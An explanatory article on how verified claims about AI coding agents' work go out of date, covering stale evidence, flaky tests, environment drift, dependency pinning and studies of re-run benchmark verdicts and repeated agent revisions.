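# How verified claims about AI work go out of date, and how records can show it

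## What a verified claim depends on

A verified claim about AI work is a statement that somebody has checked and found true. It may concern something an AI system has produced (this patch fixes the bug, this summary quotes its sources correctly) or the system itself (this model scores 80% on that benchmark). Somebody checked one version of the thing, at one moment and under particular conditions, but people go on relying on the result, often for months. Meanwhile, programmers edit the code, web pages disappear, and companies replace the model behind a service. A claim that was justified when checked can therefore lose its support without anybody having made a mistake.

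### An invented example

In this invented example, a shop converts foreign prices into euros, and customers complain that the result is sometimes a cent short. The developers give the problem to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands by itself. The agent looks up the official rounding rule on a government web page. Amounts exactly halfway between two cents are rounded up, so 2.345 euros becomes 2.35. The agent rewrites the conversion function to use a rounding routine from a library (ready-made code that other programs call), runs the project's tests, and on 1 March reports, "All tests pass."

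The report rests on one version of the code, one version of the library, one test suite and one web page.

- If a programmer edits the function in April, the test run describes code that the shop no longer uses.
- If the library's next version rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit, 2.345 becomes 2.34, although nobody at the shop has touched the function.
- If a colleague adds a test for refunds, "all tests" includes a case that the function has never faced.
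- If the authorities change the rule and the web page, the tests go on passing, because their expected answers come from the old page.

The rounding details have real counterparts. The European Union's rules for introducing the euro, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1996)499-2* (1996), require a conversion that lands exactly half-way to be rounded up. Python changed its rounding between versions 2 and 3. Its built-in rounding function used to round exact halves away from zero and now rounds them to the nearest even result, according to *r82051*, Dickinson's (2010) correction to Python's release notes. Rounding 2.5 to a whole number gave 3 in Python 2 and gives 2 in Python 3.

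### Terms

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that somebody can check | "The function converts prices correctly" |
| Check | The procedure that tests a claim, such as a test suite, a benchmark run, a proof checker or a human review | Running the project's tests |
| Evidence | The recorded result of a check, together with what the check covered and under what conditions | The log of 1 March, with the versions of code, tests and library |
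| Dependency | Anything whose change could alter the result of a check | The function, the library, the tests, the rounding rule |
| Environment | The machine, software versions, network access and resource limits under which a check runs | The agent's workspace on 1 March |
| Stale | Said of evidence when something it depends on has changed since the check; the claim may still be true | The log of 1 March, once the shop has upgraded the library |
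| Invalidation | Marking evidence as no longer supporting its claim because of a known change | Flagging that log after the upgrade |
| Revalidation | Checking a claim again against the present state, so that it has current evidence | Running the tests with the new library |

The web page counts as a dependency even though the test run never opens it, because anyone writing the tests today from a revised page would expect different answers.

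*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, limits evidence in much the same way, to the configuration, conditions and period of the check. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool that turns the idea into something a program can compute. When a check runs, the tool stores the command, its exit code (the number by which a program signals success or failure), a fingerprint of the full output and, where it can read it, the number of tests that ran. A fingerprint is a short code computed from some content, and it changes when the content changes. What the agent says about the run does not count as evidence. The tool also takes a fingerprint of the code that the claim covers, combined with all the code in the repository on which that code depends. The evidence is fresh if, for every part *s* of the code that the claim covers,

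recorded fingerprint of *s* = present fingerprint of *s*,

and stale otherwise. In the currency example this comparison would catch an edit to the function. It would miss the change to the rounding rule, since the web page is not a file in the repository, and probably also the new version of a library that the shop installs from elsewhere. A precise rule for staleness is only as good as its list of dependencies.

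Whether a claim is stale is also separate from how strong its original evidence was. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) presents a memory for coding agents that grades every stored fact twice, once for its grounds (unknown, partial or proven) and once for its freshness. If any fact behind an answer is stale, however strong its grounds, the system withholds the answer and reports what has changed. Even a computer-checked proof, which is about as strong as evidence gets, goes stale when somebody rewrites the function it was about.

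Web engineers use the same word differently. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9111*, the standard for web caching, defines a stored copy of a page as fresh until its age exceeds a set lifetime, and stale after that. The browser can then check with the original server whether the copy is still good, and it keeps using the copy if the server responds "not modified". The lifetime runs out whether or not the page has changed, so a stale copy may still be accurate and a fresh one may already be wrong. Such lifetimes are useful where nobody can see the changes themselves, but they measure age, while the definition in the table depends on change.

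### Never true, no longer true, no longer shown

Suppose somebody asks in June whether the shop can still rely on the function. An answer other than yes could have three different causes, which people tend to confuse.

The claim may never have been true. The agent could have picked a routine from the start that rounds half-cents to the nearest even digit. If the only half-cent amount in the tests was 2.335, the test would still have passed, because both that routine and rounding up give 2.34. *Decided or Open?* (2026), a paper on comparing program-repair techniques, makes the general point that tests can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right.

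A patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 patches produced by three repair systems. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Running all the tests written by the projects' developers showed that 68 of the patches, about 8%, were wrong. The auditors also generated tests to find differences in behaviour between each patch and the developers' fix. These flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. A difference is not necessarily a defect, though. When people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. The count of 68 wrong patches is best read as a minimum.

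Tests that an agent writes for its own patch are an even weaker check. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write test suites for 619 repair tasks and ran the suites against patches already known to be right or wrong. The best configuration met the usual standard on 59% of tasks, producing tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix. The tests also accepted the other correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9% of tasks.

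When a claim passed its check but was never true, running the same check again is useless, because the claim will pass again. Somebody has to write a better check. Any other claims that passed the weak check should also be treated as suspect.

A claim may instead have been true and become false, as when the library changes its rounding. In that case, the check of 1 March and the agent's work were both sound. The remedy is to repair the function or withdraw the claim, then look for anything else that the same upgrade broke. The hard part is noticing the change. Hsu and colleagues describe a case in which one entry in a lookup table takes a new value. A deleted file would have stopped the build, but here the project still compiles, even though every behaviour that depends on the entry may now be wrong.

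How often does each happen? Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, measured both in context files, the plain-text instructions that coding agents load at the start of a session. These files tell an agent where things are and which parts of a program may use which others. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about file locations in 3,346 open-source projects, and found that 2,182 pointed to paths that did not exist. Replaying each project's history, they saw that 1,737 of those paths had never existed while the statement stood, and that 445 had existed and later disappeared. Many of the 1,737 were not errors at all, only examples or placeholders that their program had mistaken for statements about the project. After correcting for this by reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 56% of the real errors were wrong from the start and 44% had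 become false. (They call the latter "stale", which in their usage means that the statement is false, a stronger thing than out-of-date evidence.)

Among broken rules about which parts of a program may use which others, a much larger share never held at all. Of 184 rules, at least 33 were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code, and only 4 held at first and broke later. Many of these rules seem to describe the program a team wanted. A tool that checks only for later changes would have missed nearly all of the broken rules, and Ghimire and Damian suggest that checking a file when it is written may catch more problems than monitoring it for drift.

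The remaining case is a claim that may well be true but has no current evidence to support it. Suppose the shop upgrades the library, the new version changes only date formats, and nobody runs the tests. The function still works as well as before, but the log of 1 March no longer shows this, because it records a run with different software. The claim should be revalidated, and marked "unknown" until then. Removing the patch would be a mistake, because it would bring back the old bug when there is no evidence that the new code is faulty.

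Hsu and colleagues' system decides separately whether a claim still has support and whether to keep the work. Their example is a price table in which the rate for one class of customer has changed, but the supplier has not delivered the new value. The system labels the claim "unprovable" and keeps the last verified value, without guessing a replacement or deleting working code. In the project that prompted their research, a practitioner was moving a game character from one generation of a game engine to the next, and an audit found that two recorded sources no longer matched. The index of evidence had gone out of date, but the finished pieces were still usable.

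Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and people who write them have terms for this difference. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) takes the terms from philosophy. Evidence that contradicts a claim *rebuts* it, while a finding that the claim's support is inadequate *undercuts* it. A wrong conversion in June rebuts the claim that the function works; the untested upgrade only undercuts it. Undercutting is still serious because claims depend on one another. In the method of *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), once a claim is unsupported, so is every claim above it in the argument, up to the top-level claim that the system is safe. If the shop's accountants approved the quarterly figures partly because "the conversion function is correct", their approval has lost part of its basis, even if every figure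 is right.

A developer can often find out which case applies by testing 2.345 on two versions of the function: the one from 1 March, with that day's library, and the one that runs now. If both answers are wrong, the claim was never true. If the old version gives 2.35 and the current one gives 2.34, something has changed in between. If both give 2.35, the claim has current evidence again, at least for that amount. This comparison is possible only if somebody kept a record of the old versions.

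### "Passed on 1 March" and "works"

The log of 1 March supports both "the tests passed on 1 March, with this version of the code and this version of the library" and "the function works". No later edit or upgrade can make the first sentence false, because everything it mentions is in the past. Philosophers call such a sentence an eternal statement, because it has the same truth value whenever and wherever somebody utters it. "The function works" is about the moment when somebody says or reads it, so it needs new support as time passes. The log can therefore be stale evidence that the function works while still being good evidence that the tests passed on 1 March.

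A dated sentence can be wrong from the start. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also covers UTBoost, an audit in which researchers fixed the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. That fix alone corrected the recorded test outcomes for 64 patches on one subset of the benchmark and 79 on another, overlapping subset.

The present-tense sentence follows from the dated one only if we also assume that nothing the result depends on has changed since. People usually leave that premise unstated, as does an agent that reports "all tests pass", and it is the part that turns out to be false. (With a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, even that premise is not enough.) Adding the date and the versions would take almost no effort and make the report more accurate, but the shop would still not know whether the function will convert the next payment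 correctly. For that, somebody has to establish that nothing relevant has changed, or run the check again.

### How much research there is

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem in AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) maps the literature on validating agents, meaning systems that plan, use tools and act over many steps. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues screened 4,767 records, kept 262 papers, and sorted each by its main concern. Of these, 105 focused on behaviour, 61 on safety, 47 on the interaction of several agents, and 35 on regulation. Only 14 (5.3%) focused on temporal validity, meaning whether evidence still holds after updates, drift, accumulated memory or the ageing of a benchmark.

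Mirto and colleagues counted papers but did not assess their quality. The exact figure is also uncertain, partly because one reviewer did all the screening. A second reviewer independently classified the same 262 papers and put only 10 under temporal validity; after the two reconciled their labels, the number was 15. Temporal validity was the smallest category in each of these counts. The study by Mirto and colleagues covers only papers that were public by 31 March 2026. *Assay*, *EA-Graph* and the study of context files all came out between August and November of that year, so the share may have risen. The count also excludes the much older research on retesting ordinary software after a change, which is very useful here.

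According to Mirto and colleagues, monitoring tools can already detect when a system or its surroundings change, but agents lack a rule for when a detected change requires action. Such a rule would settle, for instance, when a revised tool interface invalidates earlier evidence, or when a contaminated memory calls for a fresh evaluation.

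## Flaky tests and changing dependencies

Suppose the shop reruns its tests in June on exactly the code of 1 March, and one fails. The test may be flaky, in which case it may pass if the developers run it again. Or something around the code may have changed since March, such as the library version, the operating system or the machine's memory limit. The log shows the same failed test in both cases, but a flaky failure is weak evidence about the function, whereas a changed library may have made the claim false.

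### Tests that fail by chance

Common causes of flaky tests include timing, test order, network access and random inputs, and any of these could affect a test of the currency function. If the test waits one second for a service to return the day's exchange rate, it fails whenever the service takes longer. If another test switches the shop to yen and never switches it back, the currency test fails only when it runs after that one. A test that uses the network fails when the connection drops. A test that draws random prices will only occasionally draw an exact half-cent, so it will usually miss a rounding bug and pass even though the function is wrong.

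The best-known figures come from Google and are about ten years old. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. A developer who dismissed every new failure as flaky would often have been right, but Micco also describes developers who did so and later found that the code was broken.

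A year later, *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017) reported that about 63,000 of 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in a single week. That is 1.5%, far below Micco's 16%. Micco's figure probably includes tests that fail by chance only every few months, which a one-week count would usually miss.

Listfield found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky. Over that week, 0.5% of small tests were flaky, 1.6% of medium ones and 14% of large ones, and the share rose with the amount of memory a test used. Tests that drive a web browser had high rates of flakiness, as their reputation suggested, but much of the difference came from their size. Evaluations of AI agents resemble Google's large tests far more than its small ones. An agent may install software, start servers and run a whole test suite before anyone grades the result, and each of these steps can fail on its own.

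A test can also become flaky because of a bug in the product it tests. A team at Google looked at stable tests that had become flaky after a code change the team could identify, and found that such a bug was the cause in one case out of six.

Even very reliable tests can make an unreliable suite. If each of 1,000 independent tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, the probability that they all pass is

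0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the suite fails about 63% of the time although nothing is wrong. For it to pass 99% of the time, each test could fail only about once in 100,000 runs. Micco gives 1,000 tests as the size of an average Google project, and expects about 15 failures per run at the company's rate of 1.5%. If those failures were independent, a completely clean run would come up about three times in ten million. In practice failures often arrive together, for instance when a shared service is down, so clean runs are commoner than that. Google still needed ways of discounting chance failures.

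Its simplest remedy was to run a failing test again. Developers could also label a test as flaky, after which it counted as failed only if it failed three times in a row. If failures are independent, a test that fails by chance 3% of the time would then raise a false alarm about once in 37,000 attempts. But the same rule hides intermittent bugs. If a fault in the currency function shows up in one run out of five, three failures in a row happen only once in 125 attempts, and developers see a pass the rest of the time. The rule also delays reports of real breakages, from 15 minutes to 45 in Micco's example. Similarly, an agent's "all tests pass" is weaker evidence if the agent had to run the suite four times to get that result.

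Coding agents now write many tests, and these may be more prone to flakiness than human ones. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' contributions to open-source projects with 24,941 from people's. Their program searched Python files for calls that often cause flakiness, such as fixed delays, random numbers, clock readings and file access. It found an average of 0.41 such calls per file in a random sample of the agents' tests and 0.30 in the human ones. Random numbers, clock readings and file access accounted for most of the gap, while people used fixed delays slightly more often.

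These calls are risk factors, but a test can open a file or wait for a second and still give the same answer every time. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a further stage in which they would run 1,000 suspicious tests from each group 100 times, but they report no results from it, so their study leaves open whether agents' tests fail by chance more often. The agents also tried a wider range of awkward inputs, such as zero and empty lists, scoring 0.62 for variety against 0.32 for people. A team that threw out agents' tests to avoid flakiness would lose some of that coverage.

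### How much a single failure proves

Whether one failure should worry anybody depends on how common real changes are compared with chance failures. Suppose a company rechecks 1,000 claims. For 20 of them (2%), something has changed since the original check, so their evidence is stale, and the change is always serious enough to make the check fail. The other 980 claims are sound, but their checks fail by chance 3% of the time, which produces about 29 false alarms. The company sees about 49 failures, and the probability that any one of them comes from a stale claim is

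20 / (20 + 29.4) ≈ 40%.

If the company repeats the 49 failed checks, all 20 stale claims fail again. Of the 29 false alarms, only 3%, or about 0.9, do the same. A claim that has failed twice is therefore stale with a probability of

20 / (20 + 0.88) ≈ 96%.

The extra work is small, because only one claim in twenty needs a second run. But the calculation works only if the two failures are independent. If a check failed because of a full disk or a blocked connection, repeating it on the same machine a minute later will fail for the same reason. If every chance failure repeated itself, the second failure would add no information and the probability would stay at 40%. Using a different machine, or waiting a day, makes the second run more informative.

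If the claim is about an agent, the agent's own behaviour is another source of randomness. It may take different steps on two attempts at the same task and succeed only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by three models on SWE-bench Verified. A score based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model choose its most likely output every time. A score could therefore drop two points between March and June without any change in the model.

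*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to tell a real decline from noise. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall of 10 percentage points in a task's success rate takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. At $5 to $15 per run, rechecking 50 tasks once would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's tool stops running a task as soon as the results are clear enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in his own experiments.

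### When the surroundings change

Repeating a test helps when its results vary by chance, but if the environment has changed, every run will produce the same new result. The environment can change when an installation instruction has no version number. "Install the rounding library" fetches whichever version is newest that day, so the same script can install different software in March and in June. Developers avoid this by pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version.

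Pins can fail too. If somebody deletes the pinned version from the server that distributes it, the build stops and the shop learns nothing about its function. Many developers also start from a base image, a ready-made operating system that often comes with a programming language installed. Pinning an image by its fingerprint is safer than pinning it by name, because the publisher can put new contents under the old name. Many builds and tests also download files while they run, so an outage or a new firewall rule can change their result even if every version number stays the same.

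Developers often describe an environment in a Dockerfile, a script that names a base image and lists the steps for installing everything else. *Taming the Drift* (2026) gives the causes of 1,040 failed builds in open-source projects where the Dockerfile no longer matched the code around it. In the httpx project, for example, developers raised the required version of the Go language to 1.23.0 in one file, but the Dockerfile still started from a base image with Go 1.21.4. The build failed at the step that downloads packages, four lines below the line that needed changing.

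| Cause | Failed builds | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages and build tools | 680 | 65.4% | Python packages that need conflicting versions |
| System and environment | 157 | 15.1% | A missing system library |
| Build infrastructure | 112 | 10.8% | A full disk or a failed upload |
| The Dockerfile's own instructions | 31 | 3.0% | A base image that no longer exists |
| Scripts and commands | 30 | 2.9% | A failure in a developer's own script |
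| The software itself, or unknown | 30 | 2.9% | A bug in the program |

Based on these counts, packages are clearly the first place to look when such a build breaks. The counts don't measure how often builds break, because the collection contains only failures. They also don't measure how soon an untouched project stops building, because each failure appeared when developers had changed the project.

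The 112 infrastructure failures have little to do with the code. When the researchers tried out repair tools, their own tool appeared to repair 40% of the infrastructure failures in the trial. A failed upload happens after the build has finished, and the researchers rebuilt the project on a machine that did not upload anything, so any patch seemed to solve the problem. An agent can similarly get credit for repairing a fault that would have gone away by itself.

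These builds were hard to repeat even with the original settings on record. The researchers left out 387 of the 1,040 (37%) because slow or very large downloads made them time out with every tool.

Rebuilding older software from scratch is less successful. To create the *BeyondSWE* benchmark, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) needed working environments for past versions of open-source projects. An agent started from a clean operating system and installed missing dependencies until the project's tests ran. The researchers then ran the relevant tests five times and discarded any case with unstable results. About 200 of 800 candidates remained for scientific and engineering software from 11 research fields, and about 1,000 of 7,000 remained for projects adapting to a major upgrade of a package.

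Roughly three quarters of the research cases and six sevenths of the upgrade cases dropped out. Decay explains only part of this, because Chen and colleagues also removed cases whose tests were flaky or did not go from failing before the official fix to passing after it. The losses are therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of old code that nobody could get running again.

### The same test on a bigger machine

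Limits on memory and processing power can change a result even when every software package is identical. In 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out computer tasks by typing commands. The company ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. The tightest capped memory and processing power at the benchmark's recommended levels, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the tightest setting.

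Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell only a little further, to 0.5%, while the score rose by almost 4 points as the agent began to succeed with methods that the tighter limits ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

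The benchmark therefore measures something slightly different when the limits are generous. The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people use it, but they did not measure this.

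Infrastructure problems can also affect which tasks count toward a score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the environments. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the benchmark, so a later run that includes them could give the same model a noticeably different score.

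### Re-running old verdicts

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested old verdicts in two studies and found that far fewer failed a recheck than the many ways a result can change might suggest. They set their methods, and decided which results would count as a problem, before collecting the main data.

Ding and colleagues studied how network access affects grading on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. The official grader applies an agent's patch to a copy of the project and runs the tests, downloading missing packages as it goes. Cutting the network makes the grading easier to repeat and stops agents from fetching the real solution, but it might also cause the grader to reject good patches that need a download. Ding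 and colleagues used the benchmark's offline option to regrade patches that the official grader had accepted. They wanted to know whether it would wrongly reject at least 3% of them.

They sampled 312 accepted patches, of which 281 met the conditions for a fair comparison. The offline grader rejected none of the 281. For 222 of them, however, the offline configuration was identical to the one it was compared with, so passing did not test the change. The configurations differed for only 59 patches, all in Go.

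Zero rejections among 59 does not mean zero risk. If the true rejection rate is *p* and the patches are independent, the probability of seeing no rejections is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁹,

which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.95%. With any lower rate, 59 clean passes would happen more than one time in twenty, so the experiment cannot exclude it at the usual 95% confidence. In particular, it cannot exclude the 3% that Ding and colleagues cared about. For that they would have needed 99 clean passes. The assumption of independence is also generous, because the 59 patches belong to only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task tend to need the same packages. If one counts tasks instead, the experiment leaves room for rejections on up to 11.29% of them.

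The zero also leaves out tasks that the offline option breaks for every solution. On one Go task, the benchmark's reference solution passed whenever the packages it needed were available and failed every offline run because it could not download them. Ding and colleagues excluded the task, which makes sense for testing whether the grader treats patches unfairly. But for someone rechecking an old claim, it would still be a failure caused by the test environment.

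Flaky results undermined an attempt to enlarge the sample with the remaining 63 Go tasks. Two accepted patches each failed one of three offline runs. But on one of those two tasks, the reference solution also crashed once with the same error in a run where no packages were missing. Under the rules set in advance, this made the whole extension inconclusive.

Another way of grading offline did reject good patches. Instead of downloading packages, a grader can install them from a stored cache built from what the reference solution needs. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a cache for 11 tasks in which the reference solution changes the version of a package. The reference solution passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 previously accepted patches, drawn from seven of these tasks, failed. On one task, patches from three models each used a version of a small package that the cache lacked because the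 reference solution did not need it. All six patches passed once the researchers supplied the packages they specified.

Ding and colleagues chose these tasks for their exposure to the problem, so 6 out of 15 doesn't estimate how common it is. The result does show that an environment can reproduce the official solution perfectly and still give wrong verdicts on other correct ones. Anyone validating a stored environment should test it on several accepted solutions.

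The other study is closer to the situation of someone relying on an old record. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program and compares the resulting versions by their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its developers released an archive of 6,006 graded attempts, last modified in May 2025. Ding and colleagues re-ran the tests for 1,929 of them, three times with normal processing power and three times with one sixteenth of it. With normal processing power, only two of the 1,929 attempts gave inconsistent results, and both were at the same task. Reducing the processing power changed the majority result for those two attempts and no others. This does not contradict Anthropic's experiment, because there the agent had to work within the limits, while here the patches were already finished and only the tests had to run.

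In 23 cases (1.2%), all six runs disagreed with the archive. Seven disagreed because the benchmark's maintainers had since removed a test from the required list. Nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the researchers' isolated machines could not reach. The archive recorded the other seven, all on one task from the web framework Django, as failures, but they now passed.

Those seven patches passed all 42 runs on the original machine, six per patch, but failed all 42 when a co-author repeated everything on another machine. The researchers could not isolate the cause. Anyone with access only to the original machine would have had good reason to think the archive was wrong.

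The archive had been used to choose the best version of the agent and to rank three designs of the system, and neither result changed. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to flip to overturn the choice. The ranking was more fragile, since 7 flips in the right places would have reversed its top two. It held partly because of where the 23 disagreements happened to fall. Ding and colleagues did not test the choices the system had made while improving itself, and their result does not show that decisions with narrow margins are reliable.

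The researchers also tried newer versions of the test environment and the grading program. When they used environment images rebuilt in October 2026, 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts changed (0.83%). In eight of those cases, the version of the testing tool pytest had also changed. A newer release of the grading program could not read any of the 6,006 archived logs, because it requires a marker line before and after the test output. Once the researchers added those lines, the program gave the same verdict as the old one in every case, which showed that the format change alone had caused the failures.

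These results are good evidence that not all old verdicts go out of date. After more than a year, nearly 99% of the re-run verdicts matched the record, and a good part of the mismatches had an identifiable cause. But Ding and colleagues had stored copies of the environments, whereas Chen and colleagues had to rebuild theirs and lost most of their candidates. The comparison is loose, because the two groups worked with different material and asked different questions, but it suggests that the age of a result matters less than whether somebody has kept the environment that produced it.

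### The cost of pinning

Pinning keeps evidence repeatable, but the tested system can then differ from the one people use. Suppose the shop pins the March version of the rounding library for its tests, while the live website installs the newest one. The tests will keep passing even after a new version starts rounding half-cents to the nearest even digit. The log is then accurate and repeatable, but it describes software that no customer uses. If the shop pins the website to the March version as well, the tests match the live system again, but the website misses every later repair to the library, including security fixes.

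The offline experiment by Ding and colleagues, which pinned version 1 of SWE-bench Pro, is an example of a changing dependency. On 22 September 2026 the maintainers released version 2 and made it the default. It has 642 tasks instead of 731, new environment images and a grader that always has network access. When Ding and colleagues compared their pins with the current releases on 7 October, they listed their question as unverified for version 2. Their result for version 1 is as reliable as it was before the release.

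Regdrafting upgrades and rechecking after each one helps keep claims current, but upgrades can be hard work. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 203 real upgrades that required developers to change their own code. In one, a file-finding library had changed how other programs call it, so the old calls no longer worked. Luo and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and an agent program, and the best, which used GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the upgrades. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark leaves out easy upgrades that need only a new version number. Even so, it is understandable that many projects stay on old versions.

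Passing the tests after an upgrade does not prove that the software still works, either. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 Spotify report of an automated upgrade that passed the company's safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.

A team can get some of the benefits of both approaches by routinely running each check in the pinned environment and the current one, to compare old and new versions. If both runs fail on unchanged code, the developers should suspect chance or a dependency that the pins do not cover, such as the network or the machine's memory. Only the run in the current environment is evidence about the prices customers see.

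## Edits made after the check

Even if nothing in the environment changes, the log of 1 March goes out of date when somebody edits the function. The editor is often the agent that wrote it. A coding agent typically repeats a cycle of proposing a patch, running the tests, reading the result and revising. Suppose its second version of the currency function is correct, but the agent goes on to write a third. The third may be wrong, and the passing test run applies only to the second, which the agent has overwritten.

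### When another revision does harm

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, describe this risk with three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the code is correct now, *a* the chance that one more revision repairs wrong code, and *b* the chance that it breaks correct code. A revision can gain something only if the code is wrong, which has probability 1 − *q*, and can lose something only if the code is correct. On average, the chance of having correct code changes by

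(1 − *q*)*a* − *qb*.

This is zero when *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Above that value, another revision does harm on average.

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the agent is three times as likely to repair a wrong program as to break a correct one, and the threshold is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A revision raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.6, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.84. If the agent keeps revising regardless, *q* moves towards 0.75 from either side. The chance that a correct version has existed at some point can only go up. Starting from 0.5, it reaches almost 99% after ten revisions, although the final version is correct only about 75% of the time.

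Tests help because their results change *q*, the chance that the function is correct. If a pass puts *q* at 0.95, one more revision lowers it to 0.87, so the agent should stop. If a failure puts *q* at 0.1, a revision raises it to 0.36, so the agent should continue. This assumes that the test result applies to the current code. The model also simplifies by treating *a* and *b* as fixed. Programs that are still wrong after several rounds tend to be the hard ones, so *a* probably falls as the loop continues, which lowers the threshold.

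Gao and colleagues measured the effect by making a model revise its code three times, whether or not the code was already correct. They gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B 30 small Python repair tasks and ran each task five times with each of six kinds of feedback. When the model received a detailed test report on its current code, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second. Meanwhile, the share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% to 84.7%.

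With 150 runs, these percentages imply that the second revision repaired 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 correct ones. That makes *a* about 0.15, *b* about 0.21 and the threshold about 0.41. Because 82% of the programs were already correct, the second revision was likely to break more programs than it repaired. When the feedback was only "pass" or "fail", fewer programs were correct after the first revision (70.0%), but the share stayed level after the second and rose to 72.0% after the third. Most real agents can stop when the tests pass, so the experiment measures the harm from having no stopping rule, not how often agents ruin their own work.

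### Old failure reports

Comparing kinds of feedback over a whole run is flawed because the feedback also affects which runs reach a correct program. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues froze one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 tasks. They then gave the same correct programs to two models with different reports attached, five times per task. The models could return the code unchanged. The outdated report came from the wrong program, but the prompt presented it as a report on the current code.

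| Report that came with a correct program | Broken by the 7-billion-parameter model (of 135) | Broken by the 14-billion-parameter model (of 135) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated failure report | 12 | 34 |
| Detailed report on the current code | 5 | 4 |
| "Pass" or "fail" for the current code | 0 | 4 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 2 | 17 |
| Note that no report was available | 0 | 10 |

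One task asks for a cipher that shifts each letter by four places, but the wrong program shifted letters by 12. When the smaller model received the old report together with the correct program, it changed the shift from four back to 12 in all five attempts. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, and its only error was that it described the wrong program instead of the correct one.

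For the larger model, the gap between 34 and 4 is 22.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 to 37.0. Of the six planned comparisons for that model, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The difference between the outdated report and the neutral text was not significant after correction, so part of the damage may come from giving the model a long text and an opportunity to edit. The model changed the code in 78% of attempts with the neutral text, compared with 47% when a current report showed everything was fine. All five of the smaller model's failures with current reports were answers of "done" without any code, which the experiment's software treated as broken patches.

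An obvious remedy is to attach a fingerprint of the code to every report, as Tiwari and colleagues' tool does, and reject any report whose fingerprint doesn't match the current code. This rule would have prevented all 46 failures in the table's first row, because no outdated report would have reached the model.

Gao and colleagues also tried a broader protective policy in 540 new runs with the smaller model. The policy used only reports on the current code, accepted a patch only if it passed an additional set of tests, and kept the last good version to fall back on. The model broke 13 of 135 correct programs without the policy and none with it. But the policy also rejected some useful patches, and the number of wrong programs repaired fell from 100 of 135 to 93.

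The researchers decided in advance that the policy would succeed only if it reduced the number of wrong programs handed in as finished and lowered the share of correct ones by no more than 5 percentage points. It met neither condition. Wrong programs handed in went from 1 to 0 out of 270, too small a difference to show anything. Correct programs went from 219 to 211, a loss of 3 points, but the confidence interval extended to a loss of 8.5. Even the drop from 13 to 0 is uncertain, because all 13 failures came from three tasks.

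These models were small by 2026 standards, and the tasks were short functions from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. The researchers also tested a similar policy on 24 real bugs with four other model set-ups, but no set-up finished more than 12 of its 288 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence. The experiments show that an outdated report can bring back a bug that somebody has already fixed, but they don't measure how often this happens with the strongest models.

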